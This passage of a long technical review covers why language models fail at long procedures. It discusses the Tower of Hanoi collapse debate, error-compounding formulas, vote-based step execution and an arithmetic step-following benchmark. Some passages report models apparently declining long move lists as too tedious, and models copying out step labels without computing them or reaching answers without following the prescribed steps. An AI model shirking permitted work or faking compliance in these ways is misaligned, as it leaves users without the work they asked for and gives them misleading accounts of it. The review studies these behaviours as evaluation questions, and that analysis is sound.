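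Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour in Chan's test falls between the two. The model submits a list in the right format, so a simulator executes it and reports an early illegal move, as it would for an honest attempt that went wrong. Apple's evidence that errors come early therefore doesn't answer this objection. Open refusals may be missing from the data, because the published study analysed only outputs that followed the requested format, which included a sequence of moves.

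A model can also begin the right procedure and then drop it. In *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 3,000 new problems, each requiring one particular algorithm. One language model then divided the failed traces into sections, and another labelled the errors. On problems that call for dynamic programming and similar methods, the traces were often labelled as abandoning a correct approach too early. Sun and colleagues connect this to stretches of necessary but highly predictable text, which is roughly what a long list of routine steps looks like. Because a language model assigned the labels, it is uncertain how often this happens.

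Refusal may explain only part of the collapse. Goedecke concedes that he read the traces of only one model, and that the best counter-argument he received concerns the other puzzles. Models failed at River Crossing with 11 moves and at Checker Jumping with 24, and neither list is long enough to make a model refuse. Even in the Tower of Hanoi, Apple puts the start of the collapse at seven or eight disks, before the change in behaviour that Chan saw from nine.

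Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this objection and on the one about space. Instead of asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for the whole solution, they asked for the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position, so no single request called for a long answer. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too large. If models used fewer tokens only because they were asked for a thousand moves at once, asking for a few at a time should have prevented the drop.

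In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. Each received the other's latest moves, had to infer the current position from them, and proposed the next few. Performance was much worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle that takes 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth in a loop, using plenty of tokens without reaching the goal. A simulator that only checked for illegal moves would have detected no errors in those trials. One possible reason for the worse performance is that the models had to reconstruct the position themselves, but the dialogue also changed other things, and the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

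Stepwise prompting makes it hard to blame the whole collapse on refusal or lack of space, but an eight-disk solution still needs 255 correct moves, and one wrong move still invalidates it. Later experiments had models give only one move at a time.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, but gives no figure and acknowledges that there were too few trials for proper statistics. The result is still easy to believe. Chan makes the same point about Python, in which a short script prints all 32,767 moves in under a second.

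The recursive program that solves the puzzle is the same for 15 disks as for 3, apart from the number passed to it, so writing it does not get harder as the puzzle grows. It is also one of the most common examples in programming courses, and Goedecke notes that the algorithm appears repeatedly in training data. A correct program shows that a model can state the procedure, possibly from memory, but the computer running the program carries it out, tracking the position of every disk through thousands of steps.

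The results therefore don't conflict. The models knew the procedure but could not, or did not, execute it by hand. Lawsen and Chan count that knowledge as evidence of understanding, and Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves by hand without errors. But someone who tells a model to follow a procedure step by step needs it to carry out the steps itself, whereas a program that prints the right list might satisfy a user who only wants the list.

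Shojaee and colleagues say they excluded tools because they wanted to study how models explore a problem and execute steps. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, they argue, so a model that retrieved one would reveal little. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can integrate by hand. These reasons justify the design, but their other argument is weaker. They ask how a model that cannot perform sequential steps reliably could be expected to write complex code, yet in the Lua test models wrote code well and executed steps badly, at least for a familiar program.

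Goedecke and Chan also argue that adding the algorithm to the prompt did not help because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, did not help either. However, that algorithm left most of the searching to the model.

Khan and colleagues make the strongest case for tools. With Python available, o4-mini solved River Crossing for five pairs and a three-person boat, which it had failed without code. Its first plan for 20 pairs and a four-person boat was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error, and switched to moving people in couples, which worked. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, also had Python and solved the smaller cases, but on 20 pairs it ran a flawed plan and submitted the invalid result without detecting the error.

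The five-pair case is a fair comparison because only the tool changed. The 20-pair case is weaker evidence than Khan and colleagues suggest when they call it far beyond the point where models collapse. The simple shuttle works with a four-person boat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with that method or a similar one, apparently without running code.

### Random sampling

Apple's models picked their tokens partly at random, so a long list of moves gave them many chances to make an error by bad luck. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model getting each move right with probability 0.9999 would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks with probability 0.9999⁸¹⁹¹, or about 44%. They object that Apple did not compare its results with such a baseline.

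Shojaee and colleagues at Apple responded by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed on all four puzzles, including at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and four blocks in Blocks World. With sampling, R1 had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and 44.1% of the four-block puzzles, and its accuracy didn't collapse until nine disks and 30 blocks.

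If random choices were the main cause of the errors, removing them should have helped, and it didn't. The details are shakier. Apple describes the collapse as happening at "roughly the same points", which hardly fits 4 blocks and 30. At temperature zero, the same prompt should produce almost the same output every time, and Apple's puzzles have one fixed starting position for each size. Each temperature-zero score may therefore rest on what is in effect a single output. If R1 fails at four blocks more than half the time anyway, one failure there means little. (Neither percentage can come from exactly 25 outputs, the number Apple says it analysed for each size, so the sample behind them is unclear too.)

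The experiment also does not answer all of the objection. Even without random sampling, a model can make small errors when the wrong token is the most probable one. These errors would add up over a long list just as sampling errors do, which is the explanation *A model of errors in transformers* favours.

The simplest version of that explanation, in which every move carries the same risk of error, does not fit Apple's numbers. An error rate of 1% per move would put the average first error near move 100, about where Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed with ten disks. At that rate, the model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 73% of the time, yet it solved that puzzle almost every time. Either each move becomes riskier as disks are added, or the model approaches large puzzles differently, as Goedecke and Chan suspect.

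### What the traces can settle

The easiest objection to check is that the model ran out of space. A list that hit the token limit ends abruptly after tens of thousands of tokens, so counting the tokens is enough to identify it.

Refusal can also be checked largely by reading the failed outputs, counting those in which the model says the task is too long, and noting whether it worked out any moves before it submitted the list. Chan calls reading transcripts the standard remedy for this sort of mistake and warns that statistical analysis can overlook it. Apple had the traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models. In its appendix, it responds to five criticisms, but refusal is not among them, and it gives no such count. Even a full count would leave some doubt, because a model that writes "this is too long" might have failed anyway. Testing this would take a prompt that gets the model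 to persist, which may be difficult. Goedecke found that R1 wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task was even when the system prompt told it to work through the sequence.

The trace can also show that a model failed to execute a procedure it knew, as when it states the recursion correctly and then submits a list that doesn't follow it. The model may have recited the recursion without understanding it, though, and the trace can't show whether it did.

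Researchers have to use mathematics to determine whether a puzzle has a solution, because a reasoning trace cannot show this. To find out whether random sampling caused a wrong move, they would have to restart the model many times from the text just before that move. The original error was due to chance if the model usually chose correctly in the new runs, but not if it kept making the same mistake.

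## The same puzzles solved one move at a time

A small chance of error on each move becomes a large chance of failure over a long list of moves. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each move, it will complete the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi about 77% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time. It has practically no chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

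Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, and the chance falls to s after this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to about 693, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long just as reliably.

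The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects an error. If those assumptions hold, a long list of moves fails because of random errors. But a model might make the same mistake at the same place every time, or make more mistakes because it has already made some. Experiments in which the model gives one move at a time can help distinguish these cases.

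### A formula for the collapse

*A model of errors in transformers* reports that a constant risk per output token does not fit its data well, and derives a different formula. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token matters. The paper assumes that this weighting is always slightly off, and that the resulting errors add up as a task gets longer. The model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. If the error follows a bell curve and its typical size grows in proportion to the task's length, c, then:

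accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The two adjustable numbers are r, the noise relative to the threshold, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that are plausible alternatives to the right one.

In the Tower of Hanoi test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the first c moves for ten disks. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves would not work. The prompt gave the binary rule for choosing which disk to move and a second rule for choosing its destination. The smallest disk cycles through towers 0, 2 and 1, the next smallest through 0, 1 and 2, and the larger disks alternate between those two cycles. These rules removed the need to plan, but the models still had to work out each binary number, find the right label and track each disk's position.

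Accuracy still collapsed. Based on the fitted values, half the lists are correct at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. For Pro, the fitted formula compares with a constant risk per move as follows.

| Moves requested | Success with constant risk | Success under the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 25% | 10% |

The long plateau followed by a steep drop resembles Apple's results, which a constant risk per move did not fit.

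The prompt gave the model a method, so the lack of one can't be the cause, which supports the paper's explanation that errors accumulate. But the checker recorded only whether the whole list was correct, so the results can't show whether a model misread a binary number, picked the wrong label or lost track of a disk. The fit also doesn't settle how the errors build up, because a version in which they are uncorrelated, and so grow more slowly, fits about equally well on average.

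The formula also failed completely on one task, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper suggests that Pro may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made the model follow a seven-step procedure and write out every intermediate result, its accuracy fit the formula. An erratic accuracy curve may therefore mean that a model isn't using one method throughout.

### A million moves without an error

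If errors are rare and occur in different places each time, asking the same question several times should expose them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their program made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call.

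For each move, the program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a reply is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer is first to a lead of k votes with this probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each reply is 99.9% accurate, requiring a two-vote lead would produce an error-free run of all 1,048,575 moves about 35% of the time, and requiring a three-vote lead would do so about 99.9% of the time. The actual run finished without errors.

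The program also discarded replies that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those replies made such double errors less common, which suggests that a reply that breaks a format instruction is also more likely to contain a wrong move. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of sampling.

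In preliminary tests on single moves, the error rate stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. Apple's results had left open whether each move is more likely to be wrong in a larger puzzle. It apparently isn't when the model gets the exact position each time, so the trouble with listing the moves for ten disks probably comes from having to produce the whole list in one response.

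The experiment is weaker evidence that a model can follow a long procedure by itself, because GPT-4.1 mini only had to carry out one step at a time. The outer program repeated the steps, passed on the position, filtered the replies and counted the votes.

### Wrong move or wrong board

When the model writes the position after every move, its errors are also easier to diagnose, because a program can check separately whether the move follows the strategy and whether the new position results from that move.

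In the three-disk puzzle, the first two moves leave disk 3 on peg 0, disk 2 on peg 1 and disk 1 on peg 2. The next move should put disk 1 on peg 1. Here are three possible outputs.

| Move | Position written (pegs 0, 1, 2) | Right move? | Right position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,1] | [3], [2,1], [] | yes | yes |
| [1,2,0] | [3,1], [2], [] | no | yes |
| [1,2,1] | [3], [2], [1] | yes | no |

A checker given only the moves would accept the last output. The mistake would become detectable later, if at all, when the model chose a move for the wrong board.

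A wrong position also makes the steps after it harder to grade. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example of a model sorting five numbers by swapping neighbours. Starting from 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, it swaps the second and third numbers, which should give 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. It writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead, then correctly swaps the third and fourth numbers of that wrong list. A checker that compares each line with the true position will mark both steps wrong, while one that starts from the model's previous line will mark only the first wrong. Sinha and colleagues use this more lenient rule to measure accuracy per step, and it is the better rule for finding where a failure began.

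The copying errors that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping tend to occur in long runs of the same letter. When a red checker joins a long red block, o4-mini tends to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tends to add an extra blue checker to a long blue block. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which probably makes positions easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

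They also gave o4-mini the two halves of a Checker Jumping step separately, taking 32 votes on each. It did about as well on the complete step as when it was given the move and only had to update the board, so updating the board was what limited its performance. It could usually apply the strategy in the prompt but then failed to update the board correctly. Grading only the final answer would give it the same zero as a model that had ignored the strategy.

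### Hard steps that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé compared four ways of running the puzzles, always with an optimal strategy in the prompt:

- In single-shot generation, the model writes every move and position in one response.
- In iterative restart, it writes as many moves as it can, and a new prompt continues from the position it reached.
- In atomic decomposition, each call asks for a single move and shows only the current position, plus the move's number in the Tower of Hanoi.
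- LEAD, their own method, also commits to one move at a time, but has the model look several moves ahead when its answers disagree.

Atomic decomposition generally did better than single-shot generation and iterative restart, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles. The models used no tools, and o4-mini and GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, so these results may understate what the models can do.

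In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 0.08 on every move, or at most two wrong replies in the 25 samples Pushkin and Abbé took per move. Voting can correct these errors if they are independent. Even if all 4,095 moves for 12 disks had an error rate of 0.08, accepting each move only once it led by five votes would solve the puzzle about 98% of the time.

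In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves almost never went wrong, but a few went wrong more than half the time. o4-mini had such moves in puzzles with 12 or more checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 had them at 15. Voting makes errors more likely on these moves, because the most common answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer reaches a three-vote lead first only 23% of the time, and a ten-vote lead first less than 2% of the time. When the wrong answer wins, the next call starts from the wrong board and has no history that could reveal the mistake.

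The table gives the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles solved over 50 runs. The voting column requires a three-vote lead.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | Atomic | Atomic with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
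| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The GPT-5.2 results are hard to explain by random slips alone. With voting, the model solved 96% of puzzles that take 288 moves but only 20% of puzzles that take 195. It did well at both even sizes and badly at all three odd ones, whereas success would fall steadily with puzzle length if errors just accumulated. Random slips still matter, since voting raised Qwen's success rate from 0 to 100% at 14 checkers per colour, but another factor determines which puzzles voting helps the model solve.

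The hard moves also differed from model to model, which suggests that they reflect each model's particular weaknesses rather than anything in the puzzle. A vote among different models might therefore get those moves right even when repeated votes from one model don't.

LEAD first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies match. If they differ, the model forecasts eight moves from the current position and eight from the previous one. The program discards forecasts that contradict the move already made. It counts each remaining forecast's prediction for the disputed move as a vote, and continues until one answer leads by three.

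This helps because the same move can be easier in the middle of a response than at the start. With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its response began with that move, 74% when the response began one move earlier, and 100% when it began two or three moves earlier.

LEAD accepts a wrong answer without looking ahead when every initial reply contains the same mistake. This would have left success near zero for GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers and Qwen at 16, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial replies to 70. The 17-checker puzzle then took about 43.5 million tokens per solution, compared with 0.6 million for atomic decomposition without voting.

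A simpler remedy for some of these errors might be to discard boards with too many or too few cells before the vote. A program can detect such boards without being given the right move. The voting method in the table does not include the filter that Meyerson and colleagues used to discard suspicious replies, and Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear how much such a filter would help with consistent mistakes. But discarding boards of the wrong size might remove many of the copying errors, and it would show whether the hard steps need lookahead.

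### When earlier mistakes stay in the context

When a model writes a long list, its context also includes its own earlier mistakes. To measure their effect, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn, the prompt included a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers edited the history to contain wrong totals at a chosen rate and measured accuracy on turn 100.

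The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, even though an addition counted as correct if it was right for the previous total. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This doesn't show that reasoning models are unaffected by earlier errors within a single trace, because the history contained only the answers from earlier turns, without the thinking behind them, and the models' new traces didn't refer back to those answers. In Apple's test, a model writes all its moves in one response, and each move depends on the position before it.

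An old mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records one at a time, with thinking switched off. Each line of output had to include a counter, which the model got right on all 8,000 lines across 20 runs. Serval then changed one line in the history so that its counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number but kept adding one correctly, so checking each step against the line before would have found only the planted error. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

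*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found similar failures in AI agents that analyse data over many turns. In the largest group of errors specific to long tasks, a step was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result.

Starting a new call for each move prevents self-conditioning, because the model never sees its past errors. But if a call passes along a wrong position, the next call treats it as correct, much as Qwen3-8B did with the altered counter.

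### Longer procedures and newer models

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, separated bookkeeping from calculation in a procedure with no puzzle to solve. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The computation takes 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers from one call to the next. On the main provider, 21 of the 34 runs that finished gave the correct code. Another 71 runs never produced a code, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

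Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model. Majority voting removed almost all of its arithmetic errors, but most failed runs failed because the first copy lost track of the numbers or the steps. In seven long runs, the first copy skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, which it never did in successful runs. A checker would need to know the prescribed sequence to catch this, since the second copy could carry out each call correctly on the numbers it received.

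Newer models get further on the Tower of Hanoi than older ones, but some still fail at the harder levels. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), every model reliably solved the two easiest levels, but all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed completely at the fourth.

Tests of models from late 2026 mostly involve other kinds of work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) used command-line tasks with six segments each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed 47% of its runs, while GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed 16%. These figures are not evidence for the compounding formula, even though 0.88⁶ is about 0.47. The average is a geometric mean, so its sixth power has to equal the share of completed runs, even if every failure happens in the same segment.

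*ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model still affects how many steps it can manage.

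## Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

In the puzzle studies, models often had to find a method themselves or could ignore the one in the prompt. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. Its prompts spell out every step of a calculation and tell the model to carry out the steps exactly as written. Each prompt has only one correct sequence of values, and a program checks the value the model writes for each step.

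### Every step in the prompt

A procedure starts with two numbers, x and y, stored as S1 and S2. Each step combines two earlier values and gives the result a new name. Here is the paper's five-step example, worked for x = 3 and y = 2.

| Step | Instruction | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 3 / 2 | 1.5 |
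| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 1.5 × 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 7.5 − 3 | 4.5 |

Panda and colleagues vary the length of the procedure from 5 to 95 steps, in increments of ten. They also vary the look-back, which is how many steps back an input may come from. In this example, step 5 uses S4, the result of step 2, so the procedure needs a look-back of 3. With a look-back of 1, a step can use only the previous step's result and S2, which stays available throughout.

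The 55,000 examples are split into 55 datasets of 1,000, each with 100 examples per length. Twenty-five of the datasets have a look-back of 1 and cover five kinds of input (whole numbers or decimals, from various ranges between 0 and 100) and five kinds of procedure, which either repeat one operation or mix all four. The other 30 datasets use mixed operations and look-backs of 2 to 7.

The researchers ran 15 open-weight models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation to Kimi K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Each model had one attempt at each example, at temperature zero, with up to 32,768 tokens. If a model used all its tokens without answering, the researchers ran it again with the longest context it supports. This makes running out of tokens, a common objection to Apple's puzzle study, less of a concern here.

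The prompt is also much stricter than Apple's, which said only that the model "can use" the algorithm. The stricter prompt tells the model to execute the steps in order "without skipping or reordering", not to "reinterpret or optimize" them, and to show the value of each variable.

Some of the procedures have shortcuts. When the look-back is 1 and every operation is addition, each step adds y, so the result after N steps is x + N·y. A model could compute x + 95y and get the right answer to a 95-step procedure without following it, which only a check of the steps could detect.

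### Scoring the answer, the step count and the values

First-answer accuracy is the share of examples in which the first answer inside the required tags equals the correct result, with both rounded to three decimal places. Also crediting later tagged answers raises the average by only about 0.03 percentage points, because models almost never submitted a right answer after a wrong one.

The step-count measure, which Panda and colleagues call step-following behavior, counts labels such as "Step 4" in the output and compares their number with the number of steps in the procedure. Too few labels means under-execution, the right number means exact execution, and too many means over-execution. The measure ignores the values, so a model that copies out the procedure without calculating anything can still score as exact. It can also classify a correct execution as over-execution. In one printed output,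 Olmo 3 7B executes a five-step procedure perfectly but also labels the two inputs as steps, which brings the count to seven.

In 132 of the 150 outputs that Panda and colleagues read, the label matched the number of steps the model had actually computed. In 14 of the other 18, the model had restated steps without computing them. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026) found a similar gap between attempting steps and getting them right. Structured prompts raised the share of required steps that models attempted from 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%.

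Step-level verification checks the value of each variable. The program takes the first value the model commits to, recomputes it by applying the prescribed operation to the model's own earlier values, and compares the two. The step passes if they agree to within 0.1% or one unit of the last digit written. The program reports the share of steps before the first error, called the correct prefix, and classifies that error.

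### One wrong step or four

Suppose a model carries out the example correctly except that it writes S4 = 4 instead of 3.

| Variable | Value in the trace | Follows from the model's own values? | Correct value | Matches the correct value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 5 | yes | 5 | yes |
| S4 | 4 | no | 3 | no |
| S5 | 4 / 2 = 2 | yes | 1.5 | no |
| S6 | 2 × 5 = 10 | yes | 7.5 | no |
| S7 | 10 − 4 = 6 | yes | 4.5 | no |

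As with the mis-sorted list in the previous section, checking against the model's own values finds one wrong step, while checking against the reference values finds four. One is the fairer count for judging instruction following, because the model carried out steps 3 to 5 as instructed.

In this example, the two methods still agree on where the trace first went wrong, so both give a correct prefix of 20%. They can disagree when small rounding errors build up, because a trace can drift from the reference without any single step being far off. In practice this makes little difference, since at a tolerance of 0.1%, matching against the reference lowers the prefix for all 15 models by at most six percentage points.

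A third approach gives the model the correct state before every step, so earlier errors don't carry over. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) measures step accuracy this way, and separately measures whether the model can complete a run from its own states. Without extra training, the models sometimes chose a correct step but never completed a run correctly.

Step-level verification compares only numbers, so it can miss a step that uses the wrong variable when that variable has the right value. In the example, S4 is (x + y) − y, which always equals x, the value of S1. A model that used S1 instead of S4 in the last step would still pass. Puduppully and colleagues' checker for word problems looks at which quantities a step uses and is designed to catch this kind of error.

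The program also infers the type of error from the numbers. If a model's values are correct up to S6 and it then writes S7 = 2.5, the program can find that 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 and infer that the model subtracted S3 instead of S4. Panda and colleagues count this as a state-tracking error, along with swapped operands and skipped steps. They count a wrong value as an arithmetic error if no such mix-up explains it.

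### How far the models got

Average first-answer accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Six models, including Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lost more than 55 percentage points. Accuracy across all lengths ranged from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b.

The main step-level results cover ten models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Before their first error, the models completed an average of 88.8% of the steps in 5-step procedures and 28.4% in 95-step procedures.

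This looks like a collapse, but 28.4% of 95 steps is about 27 steps, while 88.8% of 5 is fewer than 5. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its expected correct prefix on N steps is:

p(1 − pᴺ) / (N(1 − p))

A 4% chance of error on every step would give an accuracy of 89% for 5 steps and 25% for 95, close to the measured 89% and 28%. The ten models differ too much for their average to show whether any one of them has a constant error rate, but the measured fall is not evidence that a step becomes harder to execute in a longer procedure.

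Arithmetic errors remained the most common kind of first error as procedures got longer, but state-tracking errors rose from 22.5% of first errors on the shortest procedures to 36.3% on the longest. This fits the idea that models lose track of which value belongs to which variable. But some of the increase may come from how the program classifies errors. The first error tends to come later in a long procedure, when the program has more earlier values to combine and is more likely to match a wrong number by chance.

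Greater look-back also made the procedures harder. With mixed operations, the correct prefix fell from 46.3% at a look-back of 1 to 37.2% at a look-back of 4, then levelled off. Wrong operands made up 14.8% of first errors at a look-back of 1 and between 22% and 26% at greater look-backs. The lower rate at a look-back of 1 is unsurprising, since there are only two values to choose from. Panda and colleagues report that increasing the look-back from 1 to 7 lowered average accuracy by 23.85 percentage points, although among outputs with visible steps it fell only from 32.4% to 22.1%.

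The step count was weak evidence of compliance. Of the outputs with the right number of step labels, only 36.9% had every step correct, and 8.8% gave values for fewer than half of the steps. A user who inferred compliance from seeing 95 numbered steps would usually be wrong, even though the inference is reasonable.

### Right answers after a wrong step

For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of all examples had a right answer but at least one wrong step. These examples made up 29% to 41% of each model's right answers.

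This might mean that the models often reached the answer by some route other than the written steps. There are several more ordinary explanations:

- Rounding can break the 0.1% limit on one step without changing the final answer much. Ministral 14B and Magistral Small had the highest rates of right answers with a wrong step, and many of their errors disappear at a tolerance of 1%.
- Some steps don't affect the answer. One printed procedure calculates S6 = S4 − S2 and then ends with S7 = S2 + S5, so a mistake in S6 would do no harm.
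- The program keeps the first value for each variable, so it records an error even if the model corrects itself. In a comparison with the reference values, using the last value instead raised Nemotron 3 Nano's prefix from 43.1% to 54.0%, though it lowered Qwen3-4B's from 52.4% to 48.2%.
- Repeated division can produce a tiny result. If the correct answer is 0.00001 and the model answers 0.0003, both round to zero and the answer counts as right.

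The published figures don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from them how often a model bypassed its own steps. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. A small model trained to solve equations without writing out the intermediate ones got 16.6% of its right answers through incorrect steps, while one trained to write them all got almost none that way.

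A trace can also have correct steps but a wrong final answer. In one printed output, Mistral 7B gives the answer 12, works through every step correctly to reach 8, then gives 12 again. Step-level verification misses this error because it doesn't compare the tagged answer with the last value. It also uses a different tolerance from the answer check, so rounding that is acceptable at each step can still lead to an answer that is wrong at the third decimal place.

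### Other reasons for a low score

An output without a readable tagged answer counts as wrong. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers could account for up to about 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy. Their contribution is probably smaller, since some of those outputs would have been wrong anyway. Omitting the answer is still a failure to follow the prompt, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could execute the steps.

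The prompt tells the model to show all intermediate steps but also says that "the output must contain only the tagged answer". A model that gives only the answer therefore breaks the first instruction by obeying the second. Panda and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and say they wanted the steps first and the answer on a final line. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs, Mistral 7B in 10.5%, and Olmo in 1.5%. The prompt's example of a correctly formatted answer, which uses the number 42, may also have caused errors. In one printed output, Olmo answers 42 to a problem whose answer is 8.

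**Number size.** Repeated multiplication produces results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and rounding to three decimal places gives no leeway on numbers that large. Average accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. To separate the effects of size and length, Panda and colleagues grouped the examples by their largest intermediate value. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 59.6% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on those of 85 or 95. Length therefore seems to matter even when the numbers are small, although the groups may contain different mixes of operations. Size matters at least as much, since accuracy on the short procedures was only 18.9% when the largest value was between 10¹³ and 10³¹.

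Raising the rounding tolerance from 0.1% to 1% lifts Magistral Small's correct prefix from 51.7% to 85.1%, which moves it from fourth place among the ten models to first. Sarvam 30B's prefix hardly changes, from 42.2% to 42.7%. The two models look similar at the 0.1% tolerance, but Magistral mostly approximates while Sarvam makes larger mistakes. Whether approximation counts as disobedience is debatable, because the prompt says to "maintain exact intermediate state", but no model can write one third exactly as a decimal.

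The main step-level results exclude the three largest models. They leave out gpt-oss-120b because it rarely showed its steps, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 because the researchers had stored only some of their outputs. On a set of easier examples available for every model, DeepSeek and Kimi had correct prefixes of over 99%, compared with 43% to 78% for the ten models in the main results. The fall from 89% to 28% therefore describes small and medium-sized models.

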